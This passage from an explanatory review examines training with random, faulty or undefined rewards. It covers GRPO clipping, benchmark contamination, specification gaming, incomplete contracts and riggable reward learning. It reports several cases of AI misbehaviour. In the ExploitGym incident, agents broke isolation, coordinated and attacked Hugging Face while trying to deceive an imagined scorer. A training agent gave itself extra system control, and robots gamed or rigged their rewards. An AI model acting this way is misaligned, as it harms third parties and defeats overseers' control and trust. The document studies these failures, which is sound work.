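where clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. If A is positive, the token gets no further push upwards once ρ exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, it gets no further push downwards once ρ falls below 0.8.

Suppose a token's probability starts at 0.02. Once it rises above 0.024, clipping removes updates that would raise it further but keeps those that would lower it, so random rewards on average push the probability back down. Below 0.016, they push it back up on average. For a token that starts at 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore counteracts only falls in this token's probability. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

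The DAPO team had described the same asymmetry for correct rewards, where it reduces the variety of a model's answers. They raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens could increase more.

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by training without clipping. The average probability of the model's tokens then stayed roughly constant instead of rising, and random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. However, neither of the two ways they removed clipping isolates its effect completely. When they removed it from the formula, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. When they prevented it by making only one update per batch, accuracy was stable, but the model was updated an eighth as many times.

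Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They derive a limit on how much clipping can alter the training signal and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal for learning. They argue that it makes the model more certain of its answers, which doesn't by itself make the answers more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with the claim that the effect is largely confined to Qwen. Some of their models were distilled, meaning trained on another model's answers, so models with the same family name may have started with different behaviour.

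Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards and sometimes a loss, and who attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation. Shao and colleagues nevertheless kept the clipping explanation in their February 2026 revision. Their first version had left the exact mechanism to future work.

### Test questions in the training data

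Another possible habit from pretraining is recalling the answer. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which was about powers equal to 2²⁴, and gave the correct answer, 7.

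On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete the text of any question and answered 2% of them correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's training data included MATH-500 problems, and that random rewards help the model retrieve them.

To test this, they generated arithmetic problems with random numbers, which couldn't have been in the training data. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. With inverted rewards, which give 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, the model quickly lost its ability to solve the problems. Inverted rewards are much more harmful than Shao and colleagues' incorrect rewards, which reward only one common wrong answer.

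The arithmetic test is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach mathematics, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gains on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in more than contamination. A habit such as setting up a geometry problem in Python could help with competition questions but not with a long sum. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which memorised answers alone can't explain. However, the model stopped using code when they retold the questions as different stories.

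The paper's own results provide a partial check of the memory explanation. On the 2024 AIME, correct rewards raised the score by 15.3 points, and random and incorrect rewards each raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate all the models' training data, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. The gains from the substitutes were much smaller on the new questions, as the memory explanation predicts.

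#### Looking inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As training with incorrect rewards continued, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, but that of the full text, including the questions, rose because the model became worse at predicting the questions. In Llama and OLMo models, both measures rose.

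They then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether the original began to give the trained model's correct answers. The results suggested that retrieval begins in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions.

Changing the neurons provides causal evidence, which the earlier comparisons of scores did not. But Yan and colleagues classed questions as "leaked" if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule would also select questions on which the model had switched to a better method. On LiveMathBench, they found a small gain, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They tentatively attribute the gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already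 had.

#### A low starting score

Part of the apparent gain may come from how researchers measured accuracy before training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, a fixed frame of text around each question, greatly reduced the accuracy of the base models before training. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement from training only raised it to the accuracy it could already reach without the template. Similarly, Shao and colleagues report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that the model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with an irrelevant piece of text as its prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. It gained only slightly more from training with random rewards.

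Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples, which are easy to add. The *Spurious Rewards* summary for ICML 2026 recommends testing several model families and including random or otherwise spurious rewards as a control. Li and colleagues made much the same recommendation for fixed datasets.

The explanations are partly compatible. Code reasoning, remembered answers and a readable format can all come from earlier training, and an update without useful information could strengthen any of them. The main disagreements are over how much each contributes to the gains, whether clipping is what strengthens them, and whether the effect extends far beyond Qwen. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show how models well above that size would respond.

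### Default behaviour or survival instinct

"Default behaviour" describes the case of equal rewards well. If every answer to a question gets 0, the model keeps answering it as before, apart from changes that spread from other questions. The term fits random rewards less well, because they do change the model. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are good, so the direction of the change depends on the model's existing tendencies, the algorithm and chance.

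As with the survival instinct, success depends on the agent's default behavior. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did well when trained with random rewards because some of its existing behaviors were useful on the test. OLMo2-7B-SFT tended to write bad code, and strengthening that tendency did not help.

The mechanisms differ, though, because GRPO has no built-in pessimism about unfamiliar actions and the model writes new answers throughout training. Clipping is meant to limit how far the updates from one batch move the model, but the limits for the next batch are relative to the updated model. A token's probability could in principle rise from 0.02 to 0.12 over ten batches if it increased by 20% in each.

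The pull towards a reference copy in DeepSeek's version of GRPO is closer to offline pessimism because the copy stays fixed, but Shao and colleagues and the DAPO team both left it out. With reversed rewards, Li and colleagues' hopping robot still did well when trained offline on recordings from a half-trained policy, whereas the language model in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test soon lost the ability it had started with.

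## Reports from real systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers removed or changed rewards on purpose and knew the correct ones. Outside such experiments, developers often discover a fault in the reward only after an agent has behaved oddly. Their reports show that a failure can happen but not how often, because people write up striking failures and rarely count uneventful runs. The reports also mix different faults. In some cases the reward is absent, and so undefined in the strict sense. In others it is present but wrong, or the agent doesn't know the scoring rule.

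### The boat race

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark because its researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a trained agent that found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear some time after a boat hits them. The agent drove in a large circle there, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players. Clark and Amodei don't say how many training runs ended in the lagoon.

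The agent received a valid reward on every step, including 0 whenever it moved along the course without hitting anything. The reward was therefore defined, but it was wrong because OpenAI wanted the boat to finish. Finishing presumably also stops the agent from earning points, so it has the same reason to delay as agents in the imitation tasks with positive rewards.

As one remedy, Clark and Amodei suggest training an agent on many games so that it can infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, which would introduce undefined rewards. They warn that the agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road has only a small penalty, and then apply this where leaving the road is dangerous. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot made a similar mistake when it extended the reward for watering plants to cacti.

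### Results that the scoring rule did not anticipate

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss a collection of about 60 such cases. The researchers, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, use the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Three of their cases involve situations that the designers had not allowed for:

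- A robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.
- A simulated hand had to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it.
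- A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it.

In the block task, the rule was too broad. Krakovna and colleagues note that it should also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. In the grasping task, the human judgements were wrong, as in the corrupted-reward problems that Everitt and colleagues analyse. A second camera might have provided the cross-check that their theorem requires.

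The sliding robot is the example most like the sleeping cat, since probably nobody had thought about sliding when writing the reward. But anyone who wanted a walking robot would have rejected sliding at once, so this reward was wrong too.

Other surprises are harder to classify. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues place the move on the same spectrum as the upturned block and say they have no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. If the designers can't decide whether an unexpected solution is acceptable, its reward is undefined, even though the reward function returns a number.

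The collection combines existing lists with contributions from other researchers, so it contains only behaviour that somebody found worth reporting. A reward function may be faulty even if nobody has reported a problem with it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a faulty reward can work well for years. In all these cases the agent scored highly on the reward it was given, unlike Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct but whose learned goal no longer matched it.

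### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

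*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is based on six days three outside researchers spent at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, including the reasoning the models produce before they act.

Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, 30–40% by the benchmark developers' estimate. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from this group.

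Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any route other than the specified weakness. The agents assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would check this by reading the record of their work, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. They therefore put a great deal of effort into deceiving a scorer they had largely imagined. METR judged that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

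This was an evaluation, which measures what a model can do without updating it, so no training reward was missing. The scoring rule would have given a result for any answer, but the agents didn't know the rule. Some of them risked failing their own task so that others could learn about the scorer. This resembles accepting a penalty to see a reward in Schulze and Evans's problems, except that OpenAI had never offered the agents such an option.

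#### Evidence about motive

METR had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and list every motive it found in their reasoning. The motives could overlap:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
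| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and wrote only that they might find something useful.

OpenAI describes the incident as reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a reward by an unintended route. It says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR partly agrees, having found an interest in solutions or records in 89 of the 100 agents, but it disagrees with OpenAI about the agents' main aim. METR's count is unchecked, but OpenAI's discussion of reward hacking has no comparable figures.

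METR's evidence has other limits. Most of the records were missing small parts of the agents' activity. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and instances of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The researchers couldn't question the internal research model behind the other 95%. An agent's written reasoning is evidence of why it acted, but it may be incomplete. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report can't establish whether faulty training rewards contributed to it.

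#### Impossible tasks in training

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company tries to repair faulty training tasks, but unstable infrastructure and subtle set-up errors make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. In May 2026, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open.

In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular "updated" time, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself extra control over the computer it was running on, used it to change the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model.

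The reward here was wrong because the agent earned it for the result, regardless of how it got there. This kind of error is especially harmful when the task can't be done within the rules. With GRPO, if every attempt in a group follows the rules and fails, the model learns nothing from that group. But if one attempt succeeds by breaking the rules, it gets a large advantage over the others, so the model can learn only the forbidden route from that task.

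To fix the reward, the developer would have to decide what reward to give an honest report of failure. If nobody has decided this, the correct reward for such a report is undefined, even if the software records a 0.

OpenAI's claim that training reinforced the behaviour is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Its researchers searched old reasoning records and found that the behaviour increased over time. They don't report a second training run with the faulty tasks repaired, which would have tested the cause.

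### When no valid verdict arrives

Infrastructure faults can leave an attempt with no reward at all, for example when a server crashes after the model finishes but before anyone knows whether it succeeded. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of early training attempts by a programming model. About 16% of the attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model's code runs. Timeouts alone made 6–7% of all attempts invalid, until improvements to the sandbox reduced this to below 1%. Other sandbox faults made the checker return wrong results, which produced false rewards rather than absent ones.

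In *iCoder-27B*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in detail how they handled missing rewards. Their model designs circuits and writes code for graphics processors. If a listed system fault prevents a verdict, the software tries again. If there is still no verdict, it records −1, a marker like ⊥ that lies outside the normal reward range of 0 to 1. It then excludes the attempt from the group's mean and standard deviation and from the update. Any failure that isn't on the list still counts against the model.

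They rejected three alternatives. A reward of 0 would penalise every task that depends on the broken server and make the fault look like a lack of ability. Treating the −1 as an ordinary reward would teach the model to avoid answers that nobody had judged. Filling in the group's mean would make the rewards appear less varied than they are.

Suppose three attempts earn 1, 0 and 0, and a fourth has no verdict. Yang and colleagues divide by the number of attempts minus one when calculating the standard deviation, so the figures differ slightly from the earlier GRPO examples. Leaving out the fourth attempt gives the correct attempt an advantage of 1.15 and each wrong one −0.58. Giving the fourth attempt the mean reward of 1/3 changes these advantages to 1.41 and −0.71, so the model would learn about 22% more strongly from the same three verdicts.

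Some of the project's test programs also stopped before completing their checks, and at first the software mistakenly counted these tests as passes because there was no error message. The final version gives a reward of 1 only if the test explicitly confirms that the circuit works.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long tasks by writing code, uses a similar rule. It excludes an attempt only if the server software identifies itself as the cause of the fault, because an agent's own code can produce the same kinds of crash. Training stalled at a score of about 47 before the rule was introduced, and comparable runs later reached 73 to 74. The server had also become more stable by then, so this wasn't a controlled test of the rule.

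#### Leaving out real failures

Some developers also leave out attempts that they could have scored. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, excludes an attempt from the update if the agent doesn't submit an answer in time or if none of its tool calls succeeds. This is meant to keep the model from learning from malformed attempts early in training. But such an attempt has failed, so a reward of 0 would be valid. The drawback of excluding it, as with masking cut-off answers, is that no update directly discourages the failure.

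*EmbodyAgent* (2026) goes further and replaces some failed attempts. If a failed attempt has accumulated more than a million tokens, the software discards it and has the model try again, with up to three replacements per group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and three of the failures are too long. If one of the three replacements succeeds, the group contains three successes, and the model appears more capable than it is. The rule saves memory, and it doesn't apply in the final tests.

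A checker that returns a wrong reward is harder to deal with than one that returns none, because the wrong reward is still an ordinary number. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples from a public collection of tasks for agents that use a computer's command line. Some checkers gave a reward of 1 to agents that had copied leaked answers, and others gave 0 to correct solutions because the reference answer was wrong. A model trained on 3,500 randomly chosen tasks from the unfiltered collection had a clearly lower average score than the paper's own model.

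#### What outsiders need to know

These training reports are examples and can't show how many developers publish such details. They do show that an outsider needs to know how many attempts lacked a valid reward, why, and how the software treated those attempts. *Explore More, Drift Less* describes its treatment, but the team didn't record how many attempts it excluded. The paper says it also lacks a test that counts all excluded attempts as failures.

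The missing number can make a considerable difference. Suppose a developer excludes 16% of attempts and half of the rest succeed. If server faults caused all the exclusions, 50% may be a fair estimate of the model's success rate, but if the excluded attempts were all the model's own failures, the true rate is 42%.

Exclusions can also change which tasks a score covers. In Yang and colleagues' project, a limit on instruction length removed only a few training tasks but, without warning, removed more than two thirds of the validation tasks from RealBench, a circuit design benchmark. Until the limit was raised, the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest instructions.

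## What undefined rewards imply for specifying objectives

Better servers would prevent many of the missing rewards in those training projects. Other gaps would remain, because designers can't decide the reward for every state in advance. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot works in a room with more than 10²¹ possible states, and a designer who set the reward for one state per second would need over 30 trillion years. Designers therefore write a short rule, such as +1 for watering a dry plant, and the agent learns from whatever number the rule returns, even in states the designers never considered.

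### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would fix the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance, which is usually impossible. Their example is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

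The table lists four of the reasons they give for gaps in contracts and the counterparts they propose for rewards. The last column applies each to the plant-watering robot.

| Gap in a contract | Gap in a reward function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | Unforeseen side effects | A cat asleep in the flowerpot |
| Drafting the term takes too much effort | Engineering takes too much effort | A separate reward for every species |
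| A court couldn't verify what happened | No known method can teach the reward | How much the owner enjoys the plants |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | A greenhouse that the owner hasn't built yet |

Leaving a gap can be sensible, as the last row shows. If the designers expect to know more next year, they may do better to wait than to settle on a poor number now. But while parties to a contract can leave a question open until it comes up, the robot's software must handle the greenhouse somehow as soon as the robot enters it.

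The comparison also applies to language models. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract would need to specify the right reward for every pair of prompt and answer, but there are too many possible answers to cover. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that in the economists' version the principal can't fully observe what the agent does. Similarly, a robot's owner can't watch the robot when she goes out.

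People usually cope with gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the standard example of a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she broke it, she might lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

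Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. A list of norms would therefore have gaps too, and the agent would have to work out what a particular community expects in each case. The paper proposes this as a research programme but doesn't test it. A language model trained on human text has probably learned that people don't like broken vases, but that doesn't guarantee that it will take the longer path when only boxes earn rewards.

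Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a warning from economics. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better than a precise incentive. Similarly, improving the reward for the part of a task that designers can measure may worsen an agent's behaviour in the rest.

### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when an agent will do unlimited damage by maximising an incomplete reward. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

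- People's utility U depends on several attributes of the world and increases with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A function C, which also increases with each attribute, must stay at or below 0.
- The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.
- The agent keeps improving its reward until it approaches the highest possible value.

They also require that, for every number u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, utility eventually falls to u or below, however low u is, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't closed and bounded for some u, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete reward.

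Two attributes are enough to show this. Let x be the condition of the plants and y the condition of the floor, with U = x + y. The robot has limited time, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 16, and each additional point of either attribute takes twice as much time as the last. The reward depends only on x.

| Plants (x) | Floor (y) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.91 | 0 | 3.91 |
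| 3.9999 | −10 | −6 |
| just under 4 | −100 | about −96 |

The reward works well at first. As the plants improve from 2 to 3, utility rises to its maximum of 6, so a short trial would give the designer no reason to worry. After that, the robot gives up more and more of the floor for smaller and smaller gains in the plants, which can approach but never reach 4.

The case u = 0 illustrates the proof. Among possible states with utility of at least 0, the highest value of x is about 3.994, where y is −3.994. The robot can raise x slightly further by letting the floor get slightly worse, but every possible state with a higher x has negative utility. An agent that approaches the highest possible reward must therefore end up in one of those states.

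This result depends on the assumptions. If the floor can't get worse than 0, utility ends at 3.91, which is lower than at the start but not disastrous. If the limit is x + y ≤ 6 instead, the robot gives up one point of floor for each point of plants, so utility stays at 6 however much it trades. The theorem doesn't apply here because the set of states with utility of at least 6 is unbounded.

Leaving out an attribute gives every change in it a reward of 0. But a reward can also be wrong while depending on everything people value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that the philosopher Neth criticised the theorem for leaving out such simplified rewards. They study a world with a finite number of states, which people rate from 0 to 1. If people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states equally, a mistake about a single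 state can make an agent pursue the worst outcome.

Their example is a railway junction with two trains. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An agent with the same ratings, except for a 1 in place of the 0, will try to cause the crash, and the more powerfully it optimises, the more certain the crash becomes.

This result shows that such a mistake is possible, but not that it is likely. To change the agent's choice, the mistake must also make the crash look better than every alternative. With the crash rated 0.5, the agent would still send both trains straight on. This is a reason for pessimism about unrated states, as in Kazemipour and colleagues' minimax-optimal policies, unless one of those states is the best. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how strongly an agent optimises, for instance by quantilisation.

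Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. The first is to have the robot keep the floor exactly as it is, so that every gain for the plants would be a real gain. This is hard when the designer doesn't know which attributes she has left out. The second is for her to revise the reward at regular intervals, each time rewarding the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the example, a small improvement to the plants takes a third of the time of the same improvement to the floor, so she should reward the plants. When both reach 3, the two improvements take the same time, and she should stop the robot.

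Regularly revising the reward guarantees an improvement only if the robot changes things slowly compared with how often the reward is revised, and doesn't waste resources. If the robot can waste resources, it might ruin the floor for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The designer also has to notice the state of the floor, and the robot must not prevent her from changing its reward.

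### Goals that no longer refer to anything

So far, the agent and its designers have described the world in the same terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. Its goal would then be undefined in every state, although nothing in the room has changed.

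De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and using the old values. With a good translation, the agent can translate a state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back and get nearly the same answer as from the new model directly. A program searches for the pair of translations, one in each direction, with the smallest total error.

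He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

The middle cell of the five is less clear because the translation matches it about equally to the second and third cells of the old corridor. If the goal had been the old second cell, the middle cell would be worth about 0.5 and the new second cell 1. These values follow from the structure of the two corridors, but the designer never decided how much the middle cell should be worth. The method also applies only to small models with finitely many states.

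The agent could avoid the problem if its goal were to maximise a signal on a reward channel, because it would still receive that signal after changing its model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want the agent to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that. He leaves open the related problem of a single model in which designers have assigned values to only some states.

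### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent might fill the gaps in its reward better if it knew which states its designer had considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She thinks only of dirt and grass, so her reward doesn't penalise lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives in.

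In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wanted. It assumes that she probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the true return the robot would earn on those maps by following the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true rewards from the written one.

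Suppose Alice wrote a reward that makes the robot go around the grass, and her only alternative was one that makes it take an equally long path across five cells of grass. If grass is really worth −0.2 per cell, and β = 1, the probability of that choice is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If grass is really worth +1 per cell, it is 1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.007. A robot that considered both values equally likely beforehand now puts the probability of +1 at just under 1%.

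The robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's choice, because neither path crosses any. She would have been just as likely to write the same reward whether lava was worth −2, 0 or +2, so the robot's probabilities for these values stay the same. The robot can therefore distinguish a zero that Alice tested from one that her formula happened to produce, even though both look the same in the reward function.

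If the three values for lava are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that planned with the average would still drive through lava to save time. The robot designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore samples probable reward functions and plans for the worst of them, much as the cautious policies did with their reward models. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, notes that the robot can look for the worst reward in each state separately or over a whole path. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that using the worst reward at each step worked much more reliably than using the worst over a whole path.

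This kind of planning also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If one option has a value of 0 under every candidate reward, the robot will choose it unless an alternative is better under all of them. Engineers often choose the zero arbitrarily, so the robot needs a meaningful reference point. If the reference point is its starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Using the average behaviour on the training map as the reference point worked best in the same comparison, perhaps because the test maps were similar.

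#### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained the robot on grids of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then measured how often it entered lava cells on test grids with 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had an input that identified lava, although the reward had never been tested on it. In the harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers describing each cell, and a simulated designer who had forgotten about lava fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the other terrain.

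Inverse reward design with worst-case planning substantially reduced the number of runs that entered lava. It worked nearly as well with the 50 raw numbers as with the lava input, as long as the reward was a simple weighted sum of those numbers. All methods did much worse when the software first classified every cell as dirt, grass or target. A robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference relied on behaviour planned with the terrain labels, which aren't a simple weighted sum of the raw numbers.

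The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method requires knowing which maps the designer considered, and it needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. The designer in the experiment was a program, and real engineers may make more systematic mistakes. The method also cannot settle a case like the sleeping cat, where there may be no true reward to infer.

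### When asking changes the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. In a monitored problem, asking reveals a reward that already exists. But if the designer's answer determines the reward, the robot may benefit from influencing that answer.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. Becoming a banker would earn the child 10 under the banker's reward, and becoming a doctor would earn only 1 under the doctor's. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants a high reward asks the mother. The child would still ask her even if doing so reduced either reward by 1, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process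 riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward it should expect to learn.

The researchers tested a robot version on a small grid. Money lies next to the starting cell on one side and a stethoscope on the other, and every step subtracts 0.1. The father is one step away and the mother two. Until the robot asks, it uses the average of the two rewards. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the return the robot expected with the return it earned according to her answer.

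| Parents' answers | What the robot learned to do | Expected return | Correct return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the robot exploits the number that the software filled in for an undecided reward. Without an answer, the money is worth half of 10, and either parent's answer would leave the robot with less than 1. The agents in Schulze and Evans's problems accept a penalty to learn a reward, but this robot calculates that it does better if it never learns the answer. In the second row, it wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it can predict, because only an actual answer changes its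 reward.

The third row shows a subtler problem. The robot can't make "banker" more likely by choosing which parent to ask, so the process isn't riggable. But the robot can still choose whose advice counts, and it chooses the father because he is closer. Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable only if the correct reward depends on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change.

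Their remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the correct reward was whatever she would have said. The robot could no longer gain by avoiding her or asking the father, and it earned the best possible return in every case. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on.

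Someone still has to define "mother" and "asking" precisely enough for a program. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process has to be worked out in advance, but designers want agents to ask questions because they can't work out everything in advance. The regular revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend raise a similar problem, since an agent could gain by influencing the next revision.

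### Whether agents seek reward

The robot in the grid chooses its actions by estimating future reward. Researchers disagree about how well this describes trained agents in general, and the answer affects how we should expect them to behave in states where they receive no reward.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward mainly shapes an agent's habits. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it won't necessarily try to press it, because training has strengthened its tendency to clear up rubbish, not to seek button presses. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the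 world.

On this account, an agent in a state without reward carries on with the habits it learned elsewhere. If the software skips the update, those habits stay the same. If the software fills in a number, that number makes the agent more or less likely to repeat what it just did, as any other reward would. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent fits this description, since it kept running to the end of the level after they moved the coin.

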